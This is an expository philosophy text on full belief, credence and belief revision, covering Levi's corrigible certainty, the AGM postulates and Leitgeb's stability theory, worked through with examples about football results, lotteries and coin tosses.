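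But if the change is so easy to reverse, something in Sarah must have lasted through Algernon's visit. Once the danger has passed, she seems to go back to treating Hannah's claim as true without weighing Hannah's reliability again. This suggests that she isn't forming the belief afresh at two o'clock from her memory of what Hannah said and her high credence in it. A standing disposition explains this best. Ross and Schroeder identify belief with such a disposition, and so does Wedgwood, whose version also explains how Sarah can tell when to set the belief aside.

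Greco comes close to the same position. He suggests we could say that a person believed the claim all along for many purposes, but never for the purpose of accepting a dangerous bet. He doubts that much depends on which description we choose. But the choice matters for how we understand other people because, as Armendt points out, we often don't know what someone else has at stake. If beliefs lapsed whenever the stakes rose, you couldn't tell whether Sarah believes what Hannah told her without finding out who was coming to lunch.

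If you say that her belief persists, you can no longer predict what she will do from that belief alone. You also need to know whether she is now taking the claim as given, which is a question about acceptance. Weatherson would rather not treat acceptance as a separate attitude, and he counts much of what other philosophers call acceptance as belief that is very sensitive to a person's interests. When he reads about a proposed minimum price for alcohol, he reasons from a simple model of supply and demand. He says that he believes the model for that purpose, though he wouldn't use it to think about the minimum wage. This account may suit the economist, but it fits the lawyer badly, since she believes that her client is guilty.

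A belief that survives a single high-stakes lunch may not survive a permanent change in the stakes. If Algernon came to live with Sarah, every lunch would be dangerous, and she might stop taking anyone's word about what is in a sandwich. On Wedgwood's definition, she would then no longer believe what people like Hannah tell her about sandwiches, because checking would have become normal. Ross and Schroeder could say much the same once she had lost the default disposition, rather than just overriding it. She would have stopped believing even though her evidence about how often people mix up sandwiches had not changed.

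## How can evidence overturn what was treated as certain?

Sarah might stop believing what Hannah told her because the stakes had changed, but people more often give up a belief because they have learned something. If the belief was a certainty, with a credence of 1, conditionalization doesn't let them. Suppose that your credence in S is 1, and that you learn E, in which your credence was above 0. Writing ¬S for the negation of S:

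$$\Pr(\neg S \cap E) \le \Pr(\neg S) = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad \Pr(S \cap E) = \Pr(E)$$

$$\Pr(S \mid E) = \frac{\Pr(S \cap E)}{\Pr(E)} = \frac{\Pr(E)}{\Pr(E)} = 1$$

The same proof applies to each later piece of evidence. But evidence can greatly lower a credence just short of 1. Suppose that newspapers make mistakes independently, and that each is 99 times as likely to report that Arsenal failed to win when that is true as when it is false. If your credence in a win is 0.99, one such report lowers it to 0.5. If it starts at 0.999999, three reports lower it to about 0.51 and a fourth to about 0.01.

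Avoiding certainty about football doesn't solve the problem, because conditionalization makes you certain of whatever you learn. When you conditionalized on the *Times* reporting a win, your credence that it reported something else fell to 0. If you later find that you misread the page, conditionalization can't raise that credence again.

Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule, which lets an experience raise a credence without raising it to 1. A hazy glimpse of a car might leave you with a credence of 0.85 that it was red. Jeffrey's rule would stop you from becoming certain of what you read, but it can't undo a certainty you already have, since it only moves credence among possibilities that already have a credence above 0. We need some other kind of change to explain how evidence can overturn a certainty.

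### Certain now, correctable later

The philosopher Isaac Levi started from the *belief–doubt model* of the pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce. On this model, someone who believes a claim regards the question as closed and has no reason to inquire further. They need a positive reason to start doubting it, usually a surprise, and the mere logical possibility of error is not enough.

*The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (Olsson, 2006) illustrates the model with an example from one of Levi's books. Before the invasion of Iraq, George W. Bush, Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld presumably had no doubt that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. They saw no point in letting the weapons inspectors carry on, because they saw no serious possibility that he lacked such weapons. According to the model, they didn't have to justify this belief to themselves, though they arguably had to justify it to the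 public and the United Nations. Many people who shared the belief later gave it up. Levi thinks epistemologists should ask what justifies a change like that, and worry less about where people's present beliefs came from.

For Levi, a *serious possibility* is one that is consistent with everything a person now fully believes. He gives the example of a tossed coin that flies off towards Alpha Centauri (repeated in Boyd, *Levi's Challenge and Peirce's Theory/Practice Distinction*). This is logically possible, but anyone who knows how coins behave rules it out. Levi says of possibilities ruled out this way, "We do not assign them small probabilities of being true" (quoted in Tamminga 2003, *A Critical Exposition of Isaac Levi's Epistemology*).

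For Levi, if you fully believe that Arsenal won, you see no serious possibility that they didn't. He therefore thinks that "Arsenal won, but they might not have" is incoherent, while a fallibilist thinks it only sounds odd. Levi was once a fallibilist himself, because he assumed that anyone who admits that her view may change must also admit that it may be false. By 1971 he had decided that a person could admit the first without the second. Hansson explains that being infallible about a claim, in Levi's sense, means giving it maximum certainty, and that the claim is corrigible if that certainty need not be permanent.

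*Fallible is as fallible does* (1983), a short reply to Levi, mocks him for dreaming "the impossible dream of reviving infallibility". The joke is a little unfair, since Levi claims that a person can't coherently regard her own full beliefs as possibly false while she holds them, not that people's beliefs can't be false.

Tamminga compares this with a case from Norman Malcolm. A friend suggests a walk in a gorge, and you worry that the stream will be dry. He says he knows it won't be, because he saw plenty of water there this morning. You will say that he knew if you find water and that he only believed it if you find the stream dry, although his evidence and confidence at the start are the same in both cases. Being sure at the start would not stop him from changing his mind when he saw the dry bed.

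### From 0.99 to 1

If full belief is certainty, you need some reason to go from a credence of 0.99 to one of 1. Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, treats this step as a gamble. A new full belief may be false, but it gives you information that you want. Let Q(y) be your credence in a possible answer y to some question. Let M(y) be the value to you of the information you would gain by ruling y out, scaled so that these values add up to 1. Finally, let q, a number from 0 to 1, measure how bold you are. Levi's rule is to rule out y if and only if

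$$Q(y) < q\,M(y)$$

Suppose that after reading the *Times* you have a credence of 0.99 that Arsenal won, 0.006 that they drew and 0.004 that they lost. If each answer is equally worth ruling out, each has an M of 1/3, and with q at 0.3 you should rule out any answer with a credence below 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. You therefore rule out a draw and a loss and fully believe that Arsenal won, so you no longer see the 0.01 risk of error that you saw before.

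Under the rule, whether Lottie should believe that her lottery ticket will lose also depends on which question she is asking. If she asks which of 1,000 tickets will win, and each is equally worth ruling out, both Q and M are 0.001 for every ticket. Since q is never above 1, she can't rule out any of them. But if she asks only whether her own ticket will win, each of the two answers has an M of 0.5, and she may rule out a win if q is above 0.002.

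### A rule for each state of belief

Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, divides a person's opinions into two parts. One is her state of full belief. The other is a rule, which he calls a *confirmational commitment*, that assigns credences to every state of full belief she might be in. Her credences at any time are the ones that the rule assigns to her present state. Using the figures above for both newspapers, and an even chance of a win to begin with, your rule would include these assignments:

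| What you fully believe about the match and the papers | Your credence that Arsenal won |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 |
| The *Times* reports a win | 0.99 |
| The *Times* reports a win, and Arsenal won | 1 |
| The *Times* reports a win, and the *Guardian* reports a draw | 0.5 |

Your credence falls from 1 to 0.5 between the third row and the fourth. This doesn't conflict with the proof, because you didn't conditionalize. You stopped fully believing that Arsenal won, then used the rule to set your credence based on what you still believed.

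The rule agrees with conditionalization when a person adds a belief, and it reverses conditionalization when she drops one. But people can also revise the rule itself if they have good reason to. Here Levi disagrees with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who at one time described such rules as permanent dispositions of a mature reasoner. (Levi also allows the rule to assign a range of credences where the evidence doesn't support a single number.)

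Levi separates the two parts because he thinks full beliefs, unlike credences, can be true or false. This fits the earlier verdict that Lottie was not mistaken about anything. A person who wants to avoid error therefore has to be careful about her full beliefs in a way that doesn't apply to her credences.

### Why a probability of 1 is not enough

Peter Gärdenfors, a founder of the formal theory of belief revision, suggested a simpler account, in which a person fully believes whatever she gives a credence of 1. Levi agrees that full belief requires a credence of 1 but denies that this is enough.

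His example is a game in which someone tosses a coin until it first lands heads. The probability that the game is still going after n tosses is (1/2)ⁿ, which is below one in a million after twenty. The probability that it never stops is 0, so the probability that it eventually stops is 1. Yet it might never stop, since nothing about the coin rules out an endless run of tails. So you should have a credence of 1 that the game will stop, without fully believing it. But you can fully believe that it will either stop or go on for ever.

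Levi also imagines a statistician estimating a quantity that could be any real number, who spreads her credence evenly over the whole number line. If she divides the line into infinitely many intervals of equal length, her credence that the quantity lies in any given interval is 0. If a credence of 1 were full belief, she would fully believe of each interval that the quantity lies outside it, while also fully believing that it lies in one of them. This is the lottery paradox with infinitely many tickets, and even requiring a credence of 1 for belief doesn't prevent it. Levi calls claims of this kind "almost certain" and reserves "full belief" for claims whose falsity is not a serious possibility.

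### Two reasons to give up a certainty

*Contraction* is giving up a belief without adopting its negation. On Levi's account, your reason for contracting can't be that a full belief might be false, because while you hold the belief, you don't think it could be false. He recognises two other reasons for contraction.

One reason to give up a settled belief is that your beliefs have come to contradict each other. People usually add what they see and what reliable sources tell them to their beliefs without weighing it up first. Levi calls this *routine expansion*, and he thinks it is reasonable if you were already sure that the routine was reliable enough. But a reliable routine can still go wrong. Suppose you fully believe that Arsenal won, but the *Guardian*, whose football results you routinely believe, reports a draw. You now believe both that Arsenal won and that the match was a draw. Everything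 follows from a contradiction, so your beliefs no longer separate serious possibilities from the rest, and you can't use them to plan or inquire until you give something up.

Tamminga describes three ways to resolve the conflict. You could stop trusting the *Guardian*'s results and go back to believing that Arsenal won. You could give up that belief and accept that the match was a draw. Or you could doubt both the *Guardian* and your earlier belief, and keep only what the first two solutions have in common.

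It is not obvious how you could choose between these using beliefs that contradict each other. Olsson pressed this objection, and Levi (2003), in *Contracting from epistemic hell is routine*, conceded that leaving a contradiction can't be a deliberate choice. He now treats it as another routine, which the person designs while her beliefs are still consistent. Tamminga also finds it odd that a person with contradictory beliefs supposedly believes everything, yet seems to remember perfectly well what she believed before and how much she valued it.

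Levi's other reason for contraction is to give a rival theory a fair test. Suppose that a physicist around 1915 fully believes Newton's theory of gravity, and that Einstein proposes a conflicting theory that explains a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's does not. If she judges Einstein's theory by her present beliefs, she has to reject it as certainly false. To test it fairly, she must first stop fully believing Newton's theory and treat either theory as possibly true. She can then look for evidence, and may end up returning to Newton's theory. She has to think the test is worth temporarily giving up something she takes to be true.

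An inquirer who wants to end up with the whole truth seems to have little reason to give up a belief, because she thinks she already has part of that truth and may never get it back if she lets it go. Olsson explains that Levi attributes this goal to Peirce, under the name "messianic realism", and rejects it because it would make every belief incorrigible. Under Levi's alternative, "secular realism", an inquirer should try to avoid error only at the next step. Dropping a belief is safe at that step because it adds no false ones. But she may look many steps ahead for valuable information, and she may see that giving up part of her present theory is the best way to a richer one. In *How infallible but corrigible full belief is possible*, Levi (2016) similarly thinks William James should have told us to seek information and avoid error, rather than to seek truth and avoid error.

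This lets the physicist proceed, but two steps from now she may come to believe Einstein's theory, which she is now certain is false. If she wants to avoid false beliefs, it seems arbitrary for her to care only about those she might acquire at the next step.

### Choosing what to lose

A person who contracts her beliefs often has a choice of what to give up. She can't drop the least probable one, because all her full beliefs have a probability of 1. Levi argues that she should lose as little valuable information as possible, where the value depends on qualities such as precision, simplicity and explanatory power.

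Suppose you fully believe that Arsenal won and that a win was enough to put them top of the league, so you also believe they are top. A friend who follows football closely says they are second, and you decide to consider whether she is right. You must then give up either your belief that they won or your belief that a win was enough. The second belief rests on everything you know about the other clubs' points, so you might have to give up some of that too. If you care about the league as a whole, you lose less by giving up the belief that they won. If the two losses were equally bad, Levi would have you keep only the beliefs you would keep under either option, so you would suspend judgement on both claims.

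Someone reporting on the match might make the opposite choice, since the result would matter more to her than the table. Tamminga complains that Levi lists the values involved without saying how to measure them or weigh them against each other, and notes that Levi himself calls the assumption of exact numbers "excessively unrealistic". In everyday cases a rough comparison may be all you need. It seems more worrying that a very informative belief can still be the wrong one. The rule could lead you to keep a grand theory and drop a humble observation that conflicts with it, just because the theory is more informative. The formal theory of belief revision, which puts general conditions on any contraction, also leaves open which belief to give up.

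### Evidence with a probability of 0

The proof that certainty is permanent assumes that the evidence had a probability above 0, so evidence with a probability of 0 may also be able to overturn a certainty. Suppose a pointer is equally likely to stop anywhere on a circle. The probability that it stops exactly at north is 0, so your credence that it will stop somewhere else is 1. Someone who watched it then tells you, truthfully, that it stopped exactly at north or south. Your credence that it stopped somewhere other than north should now presumably fall to 1/2.

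The usual formula can't give this answer, because it divides 0 by 0. But we can take conditional probabilities as basic, or *primitive*, instead of defining them by the formula. A person can then have a credence in one claim given another even if her credence in the other is 0. Levi associates this approach with the statistician Bruno de Finetti. He thinks it is the way to read off full beliefs from a person's credences, if they are to be read off at all. The serious possibilities are the claims on which her conditional credences are defined, and she fully believes a claim if its negation is not a serious possibility. Levi notes that the approach means giving up a common assumption about how infinitely many probabilities add up, one that many mathematicians would want to keep.

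Primitive conditional credences explain how you can lose an "almost certain" belief, like the one about the pointer. On Levi's definition, though, they don't help with full belief. If you fully believe that Arsenal won, you have no credences conditional on their not having won, so you still need to contract your beliefs. We could extend conditional credences to those cases too, but then we could no longer use them to tell which possibilities are serious.

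The method also requires you to have had a credence of 0 in the evidence that changes your mind. Suppose your credence that Arsenal won is 1, but would be 0.5 given a *Guardian* report of a draw. If your credence that the report would appear were even one in a million, your credence that Arsenal didn't win would have to be at least 0.5 × 0.000001, which is above 0 and so contradicts your certainty. You would therefore need a credence of 0 in every report that could make you doubt the result. That may be reasonable for a pointer stopping at an exact point, but it is not reasonable for a newspaper report.

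### Bringing back what the context left out

The views of Clarke and Greco suggest that a certainty can also end when you stop ignoring a possibility. For example, if your credence in a win is 1 only because you are ignoring the possibility of a misprint, it can fall once you take that possibility into account. David Lewis's theory of knowledge, which Salow discusses in *Lewis on Iterated Knowledge*, has a similar structure. For Lewis, a person knows a claim if her evidence rules out every possibility in which it is false, except those properly ignored in the context.

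When you read the *Guardian*, the conflict makes you think of misprints. Taking that possibility seriously again lowers your credence in a win to 0.99, and conditionalizing on the new report then lowers it to 0.5. But the 0.99 can't come from your previous credences, which gave a misprint no weight, so you must have had some other guide to how likely a misprint was. Wedgwood's theoretical credences could provide one, and so could Levi's rule for how confident you should be in a state where you believe less. A change of context therefore explains why you reopen the question, but doesn't by itself explain what you should think once you have.

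It also makes questions easy to reopen. A friend might end your certainty just by mentioning misprints, whereas Levi requires a good reason to reopen a question. Your certainty can return just as easily when you stop thinking about misprints. But after reading the *Guardian*, you could hardly go back to ignoring a possibility that is as likely as not.

### Did Peirce have two standards?

If serious possibility varied with the context, a person could have one standard for practical decisions and another for science. Levi insists on a single standard for both, and he accused Peirce of having two. His argument, as Boyd sets it out, is that Peirce was committed to three claims that can't all be true:

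- Any belief is open to revision.
- Every logical possibility about matters of fact is a serious possibility.
- What a person knows determines which possibilities are serious for her.

Knowing that coins don't fly into space would rule out a logical possibility. So if the last two claims are true, nobody knows anything beyond logic and mathematics. Levi thinks those truths can't be revised, so nothing anyone knows could be revised, which contradicts the first claim.

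Peirce wrote that what you do not doubt at all "you must and do regard as infallible, absolute truth". But he wrote that a scientist must be ready "to dump his whole cart-load of beliefs" as soon as experience is against them. Levi took him to mean that people need settled beliefs in practical life and should have none in science.

Elizabeth Cooke objects that on this reading scientists in the laboratory would have to entertain the doubts that Peirce elsewhere dismissed as "paper" doubts. She thinks Peirce was switching between the point of view of an inquirer, who doesn't doubt her beliefs, and that of a philosopher looking on, who sees that those beliefs could be mistaken. Cheryl Misak argues that someone can have no doubt about a belief but can't be absolutely certain that it would survive all further inquiry. Boyd finds neither solution satisfactory. He thinks Cooke's inquirer would have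 to choose when to doubt, which people can't do, and that Misak's distinction brings back the bare logical possibilities as soon as someone asks whether she knows that she knows.

On Boyd's own reading, Peirce was only describing a difference between science and practical life. Peirce used "science" to mean the pursuit of truth with no further purpose. He thought of beliefs as habits of action, so science in this sense involves no beliefs. A person who worries about bare logical possibilities in practical life is wasting her time, because the worry won't change what she does, but she breaks no rule of good reasoning.

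In *Peirce, Levi, and the Aims of Inquiry*, Misak argues that Levi's criticisms do not apply to Peirce and that the two agree on the fundamental issues, including certainty and the revision of belief. According to Olsson, Levi has since moved closer to his critics and now finds it implausible that Peirce had a double standard, given the context of the remark about the cart-load.

Peirce and Levi seem to disagree about what to learn from history. Peirce argued that since many theories once taken for the absolute truth have turned out to be false, we should make no absolute claims now. Levi replies that we can only judge the old theories false by relying on our present beliefs, so we can't use their failure to show that our present beliefs contain errors too. He asks why we should trust our belief that those theories failed but doubt our other beliefs.

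This shows that we can't doubt everything at once, but Peirce's argument doesn't require us to. The historian relies on what she knows about books to conclude that hers probably contains a mistake, without having to single out any page. On Levi's view, she can't fully believe all 300 claims and also fully believe that one of them is false, because these beliefs contradict each other and she would have to give at least one up. He would presumably say that she considers some of the claims only very probable. But then careful people would not fully believe many of the claims they publish.

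### Why guard against what cannot happen?

People often take precautions in case something they regard as settled is false, which is hard to make sense of if Levi is right. A precaution is worth taking only if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the money or effort it takes. For someone who is certain, the expected loss is 0, however bad a mistake would be. So the man who was quite sure he would get his book back would be wasting ten cents' worth of effort by writing his name in it. Sarah's caution over Algernon's lunch is as hard to explain on Levi's account as it was on the assumption that her credence was 1.

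Levi could say that Sarah doesn't fully believe what Hannah told her. But a severe enough allergy could make her hesitate over almost anything she has been told, so on this view she would have very few full beliefs. Levi could instead say that she should contract before she serves lunch, but neither of his reasons for contraction applies. Her beliefs don't contradict each other, and she isn't testing a rival theory about the sandwiches; only the stakes have changed. Olsson mentions a related criticism by Mark Kaplan, who argues that what a person knows can depend on what is at stake for her. Levi wants the standards of inquiry to be independent of such practical concerns.

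Levi's later view, that people plan in advance how to get out of a contradiction, raises a similar difficulty about guarding against false beliefs. Someone who is certain of all her beliefs seems to have no reason to make such a plan. She might answer that she is certain only of her present beliefs, and that she will pick up others from newspapers and from her own eyes, some of them false. This gives her a reason to plan, but not a reason to plan on giving up a present belief. If she is certain that Arsenal won, she is also certain that any future report of a draw will be wrong, so she should plan to reject the report and keep believing that Arsenal won. (The dogmatism puzzle, about whether knowing something entitles you to dismiss evidence against it, starts from much the same thought.) A plan that might tell her to give up that belief makes sense only if she allows that it might be false.

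Levi can offer one more reason to be open. When two people disagree, they may both fall back on the beliefs they share, so that they can inquire together without begging the question against each other. Before the invasion of Iraq, the American officials and the governments that doubted the weapons existed could have suspended judgement about them and let the inspectors carry on. But if the officials were certain, they could have seen this only as a way to persuade others, not as a way to find out whether they were wrong. An official with a credence of 0.95 that the weapons existed could have seen it as a way to find out, because she would have recognised a 1 in 20 chance that they did not.

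## Which beliefs should survive new evidence?

Most of what people learn doesn't contradict what they already believe. If you believe that Arsenal won and then read that the winning goal came in the last minute, you just add that detail to your beliefs. But if you read in the *Guardian* that the match was a draw, and believe it, you have to give up your belief that Arsenal won. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory that covers both kinds of change. Philosophers call it AGM, after their initials, and it is the standard theory of belief revision.

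### The AGM postulates

AGM represents a person's beliefs as a consistent, deductively closed set of claims and leaves out credences. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, so Levi suggested reading the set as what a person is committed to believing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways such a set can change. *Expansion* adds a claim, along with everything that now follows. *Contraction* removes a claim. *Revision* adds a claim while keeping the set consistent, which may require removing others. Levi showed how to build a revision from the other two. To accept the *Guardian*'s report, you first give up your belief that the match was not a draw, and with it your belief that Arsenal won. Then you add that it was a draw.

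Gärdenfors proposed six basic conditions, or postulates, for a rational revision:

- *Closure*: you end up believing everything that follows from your beliefs.
- *Success*: you believe the new information.
- *Inclusion*: you believe only what follows from your old beliefs together with the new information.
- *Preservation*: if the new information is consistent with your old beliefs, you keep them all.
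- *Consistency*: your new beliefs are consistent, unless the new information contradicts itself.
- *Extensionality*: logically equivalent pieces of information have the same effect.

Two further postulates extend Inclusion and Preservation to information that comes in two parts. Success is questionable because sources of information, such as newspapers, make mistakes, and some theories drop it.

If new information is consistent with your beliefs, Inclusion and Preservation together require you to add it, draw the consequences and change nothing else. If it contradicts your beliefs, the postulates don't determine which ones to give up. Gärdenfors therefore supposed that people rank their beliefs by *entrenchment*, meaning roughly how much they need each one for planning and solving problems. When you learn something, you keep only the beliefs that are more entrenched than its negation. He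 and Makinson proved that the revision rules satisfying all eight postulates are exactly those that come from such rankings. But a revision gives you new beliefs without a new ranking, so AGM doesn't determine how you should respond to the next piece of evidence.

Inclusion is more demanding than it looks. Suppose you see a hundred ravens, all black, and come to believe that all ravens are black. Inclusion requires this belief to follow from what you believed beforehand together with what you saw. So before seeing any ravens, you must have believed that if the first hundred were black, all ravens were. It is odd to be sure in advance that if there are any exceptions, at least one will be among the first hundred.

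### When evidence contradicts nothing

Preservation matters more for settled beliefs. If it is correct, evidence can overturn something you believe only by contradicting something you believe. Gärdenfors proved that a person satisfies the AGM postulates if she believes exactly what she gives a credence of 1 and updates by conditionalization, at least for evidence with a credence above 0. Preservation then holds because conditionalizing on such evidence never lowers a credence of 1.

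Preservation can accommodate the newspaper case, which looks like a counterexample because you would stop believing that Arsenal won if the *Guardian* reported a draw. Salow points out that when you read the result in the *Times*, you also come to believe that the *Guardian* reports the same result, because it is a decent paper. A *Guardian* report of a draw would therefore contradict one of your beliefs, and Preservation allows you to drop others in response. You may think that some bad newspapers could well have printed the wrong score, but finding that one of them did would not make you doubt the *Times*.

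Salow says the same about undercutting evidence. If you had reason to think red lamps might be shining on a wall, just looking at the wall didn't entitle you to believe it was red. This defence is plausible, though it means that if you have a belief about one match, you also have a belief about any good newspaper you might pick up next.

Other cases are harder to explain in this way. In an example from Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin, Sophia wonders whether either of her colleagues, Alice and Bob, owns a certain Ford. She has seen Alice driving one just like it, and she has weaker evidence that it is Bob's, because his brother owns a Ford dealership. She concludes that one of them owns it, without deciding which. Alice then tells her that the Ford she was driving was a rental and that she doesn't own a car. This is consistent with everything Sophia believes, so by Preservation she must keep her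 belief that one of them owns the Ford. She must therefore conclude that it is Bob's, even though her only evidence for this is his brother's dealership.

It would be more sensible for her to stop believing that either of them owns it. Suppose her credences were 0.6 for Alice, 0.3 for Bob and 0.1 for neither. When she rules out Alice, her credence that one of them owns the car falls from 0.9 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. With a threshold of 0.8, she believes that one of them owns it before talking to Alice but not afterwards, so the threshold view breaks Preservation too.

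In Robert Stalnaker's example, all the evidence is reliable. Sophia believes that the composer Verdi was Italian and that Bizet and Satie were French. She learns that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots, and concludes that they were either both French or both Italian, but she still believes that Satie was French. Then she learns that Bizet and Satie were compatriots. This is consistent with her beliefs, so by Preservation she must keep them and conclude that all three were French. Yet she could reasonably think that they may all have been Italian.

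Defenders of Preservation reply that these stories leave out some of what Sophia believes or learns, and that filling in the details would remove the counterexamples. Sophia may already have believed that Alice owned the car she was driving, in which case Alice did contradict her. But the simpler explanation is that Sophia's belief about the Ford rested mainly on having seen Alice in one, and lost its support when Alice explained. AGM doesn't record which beliefs support which, so it can't represent that loss. Gärdenfors himself said that a theory that did would need more cautious postulates.

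### Believing what stays probable

Suppose we keep Preservation and also hold that belief requires a credence above some level r. Then whenever you learn something consistent with your beliefs, you keep them all, so your credence in each must stay above r. Leitgeb proved this result, and his stability theory makes this stability a condition on rational belief. He calls the condition the *Humean thesis*, because David Hume described beliefs as steadier than other ideas.

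To state it exactly, let K be your strongest belief, from which all the others follow. K is stable if

$$\Pr(K \mid E) > r \quad \text{for every } E \text{ with } \Pr(E) > 0 \text{ that is consistent with } K$$

Suppose that before you see a newspaper, your credences are 0.45 that Arsenal won, 0.40 that they drew and 0.15 that they lost, and that r is one half. To find out whether you may believe that they did not lose, go through everything you could learn that is consistent with it:

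| What you learn about the match | Credence that Arsenal did not lose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 |
| It was not a draw | 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 |
| Arsenal did not win | 0.40/0.55 ≈ 0.73 |
| Arsenal won, or drew, or did one of the two | 1 |

The credence is above one half in every row, so the belief is stable. "Arsenal won" is not stable, because your credence in it is only 0.45 even before you learn anything.

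The lowest figure in the table comes from evidence that leaves open only one possibility in K and every possibility outside K. So when r is one half, K is stable if each possibility in K is more probable than all those outside K combined. Flaminio and colleagues found the same condition for closed threshold beliefs. A higher r is stricter. At 0.75, for example, you could not believe even that Arsenal did not lose.

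A belief need not survive evidence that contradicts your other beliefs, even if the evidence is consistent with that belief. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu 2026), a paper mainly about Hume's account of causal belief, illustrates this with credences of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Suppose these are your credences that Arsenal won, drew and lost. You believe that they won, and therefore that they did not lose. If you learned that they had not won, your credence that they did not lose would drop from 0.99 to 0.5. But that evidence contradicts your belief that they won, so it doesn't count against the stability of your beliefs as a whole.

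### How finely to divide the question

Leitgeb's theory avoids the lottery paradox, but it can prevent you from believing that a particular ticket will lose. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, you treat each ticket's winning as a separate possibility, and you believe that ticket 1 will lose. Then you learn that either ticket 1 or ticket 2 has won. This is consistent with your belief, but it lowers your credence that ticket 1 loses from 0.999 to exactly one half, so the belief was not stable. The same goes for any other belief that rules out a ticket, so you can believe only that some ticket will win.

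Now suppose that you hold ticket 1 and distinguish only two possibilities, that it wins or that it loses. Your credence that it will lose is 0.999, and the only news consistent with that belief is that it has lost, which would raise your credence to 1. The belief is therefore stable. So you believe that you will lose if you ask whether you will win, but not if you ask which ticket will win, although your evidence is the same.

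Intermediate ways of dividing the lottery give stranger results. Suppose you list 499 of the tickets separately and group the other 501 as "one of the rest". Your credence that one of the rest will win is 0.501, and your credence that one of the listed tickets will win is 0.499, so with r at one half you may believe that all 499 will lose. If you list one more ticket, both credences become 0.5, and you are no longer permitted to believe of any particular ticket that it will lose.

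Levi's rule for forming full beliefs also depends on the question being asked, and people do seem to answer "Will I win?" more readily than "Who will win?". But this dependence makes Preservation less impressive, because the theory protects beliefs only from evidence that you can express using the possibilities you distinguish. Suppose you believe that your ticket will lose, and the organiser announces that the winner is either you or your neighbour. Your credence that you will lose falls to one half, and you would surely drop the belief. Yet if you distinguish only "mine wins" and "mine loses", you can't represent the announcement. If you list the tickets separately, you can represent it, but then you wouldn't have believed that your ticket would lose in the first place.

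Kelly and Lin found a case that does not depend on a lottery. A doctor has a credence of 1/2 that her patient will survive exactly one month, 1/4 that he will survive exactly two, 1/8 that he will survive exactly three, and so on. Her credence that he will be dead within a year is above 0.999. But for any limit she sets on his survival, the last month within it is exactly as probable as all later months combined, so no limit is stable. If she moves 0.001 of her credence from the third month to the first, her credence in the second month is still 0.25, but her credence in all later months combined falls to 0.249. She may now believe that he will be dead within two months. Such a small change in her credences should not make so much difference to what she may tell his family.

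### What to believe after learning something

The Humean thesis relates a person's beliefs to her credences at a single time. Wu argues that it doesn't fully determine which beliefs she should keep when she learns something. If she believes a claim and conditionalizes on evidence consistent with all her beliefs, her credence in the claim stays above the threshold r. She then can't believe its negation without violating the thesis, but she can stop believing the claim.

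For example, you might have credences of 0.45 in an Arsenal win, 0.40 in a draw and 0.15 in a loss, and believe that Arsenal did not lose. You then learn that the match was not a draw, which raises your credence in a win to 0.75. The thesis permits you to believe that Arsenal won. It also permits you to believe only that they either won or lost, since you are certain of that. If you took the second option, you would give up your belief that they didn't lose, even though it is consistent with the evidence and still probable. Your beliefs would satisfy the thesis throughout, but you would have violated Preservation.

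An earlier version of Leitgeb's theory, the *stability rule*, prevents this by requiring you to believe the strongest stable claim at each time. Under this rule you must conclude that Arsenal won, and in general you keep all your beliefs whenever the evidence is consistent with all of them together. But the rule violates Inclusion. Suppose you instead learn that Arsenal did not lose, which you already believed. Your credence in a win rises from 0.45 to 0.45/0.85, or about 0.53, which makes "Arsenal won" stable. You therefore come to believe that they won, although this doesn't follow from anything you believed before.

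The stability rule also conflicts with reasoning by cases. Suppose your credence that Arsenal won is 0.6, and that rain, which you think is as likely as not, makes no difference to that credence. You would believe that Arsenal won if you learned that it had rained, or if you learned that it had stayed dry. But before you learn which, the four combinations of result and weather have credences of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and no informative claim is stable, including "Arsenal won". You could believe that they won if you ignored the weather.

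*Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* examines which patterns of revision the stability rule can produce. A pattern assigns to each possible piece of evidence the strongest claim that a person would believe after learning it. For cases with finitely many possibilities, the paper's main theorem states conditions that a pattern meets if and only if the stability rule would produce it from some credences.

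The theorem helps with what Kelly and Lin call the *tracking problem*. A person with both credences and beliefs could respond to evidence by updating her credences and then working out what to believe, or by revising her beliefs directly. The two methods should agree, but Kelly and Lin showed that, on plausible assumptions, no AGM revision policy always agrees with conditionalization. Stable revision does agree, because it starts from the updated credences. The theorem describes the same revisions without reference to credences, so in principle a person could carry them out directly.

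That description is complicated, though. In AGM, you can rank the possibilities by how plausible they are and believe that the truth is among the most plausible ones that the evidence leaves open. No such ranking can describe stable revision. In the match example, you at first leave open both a win and a draw, so neither ranks above the other. Yet when you learn that Arsenal did not lose, you rule out a draw, which the ranking would allow only if a win had ranked above a draw from the start.

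Instead, the theorem uses a variant of Dana Scott's *cancellation axioms*, which are conditions under which a set of comparisons such as "A is more likely than B" could come from a single assignment of probabilities. If two equally long lists of claims contain the same number of true claims in every possibility, the probabilities on each list must add up to the same total. So if one claim is more probable than its counterpart on the other list, some other claim must be less probable than its counterpart. The paper acknowledges that such conditions can implicitly encode facts about probability. If beliefs are supposed to spare people from calculating with credences, having to check conditions like these would be little improvement.

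### The coin and the suitcase

Leitgeb accepts these drawbacks partly to save Preservation, but Salow doubts that it is worth saving and gives a simple case to show why. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and you don't see how many tosses it takes. You should surely believe something about the number, such as that it wasn't a million. Suppose you believe there were fewer than 12 tosses but leave open that there were 8.

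There were at least 12 tosses only if the first 11 all landed tails, and the probability of that is 1/2¹¹, or 1/2048. Now you learn that there were at least 8. This is consistent with your beliefs, so by Preservation you should go on believing that there were fewer than 12. But the first 7 tosses have now landed tails, and only 4 more tails are needed to reach a twelfth toss:

$$\Pr(\text{at least } 12 \mid \text{at least } 8) = \frac{1/2^{11}}{1/2^{7}} = \frac{1}{2^4} = \frac{1}{16}$$

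The chance that there were 12 or more tosses has risen from 1 in 2,048 to 1 in 16. It seems reasonable to stop believing that there were fewer than 12, and stubborn to keep believing it.

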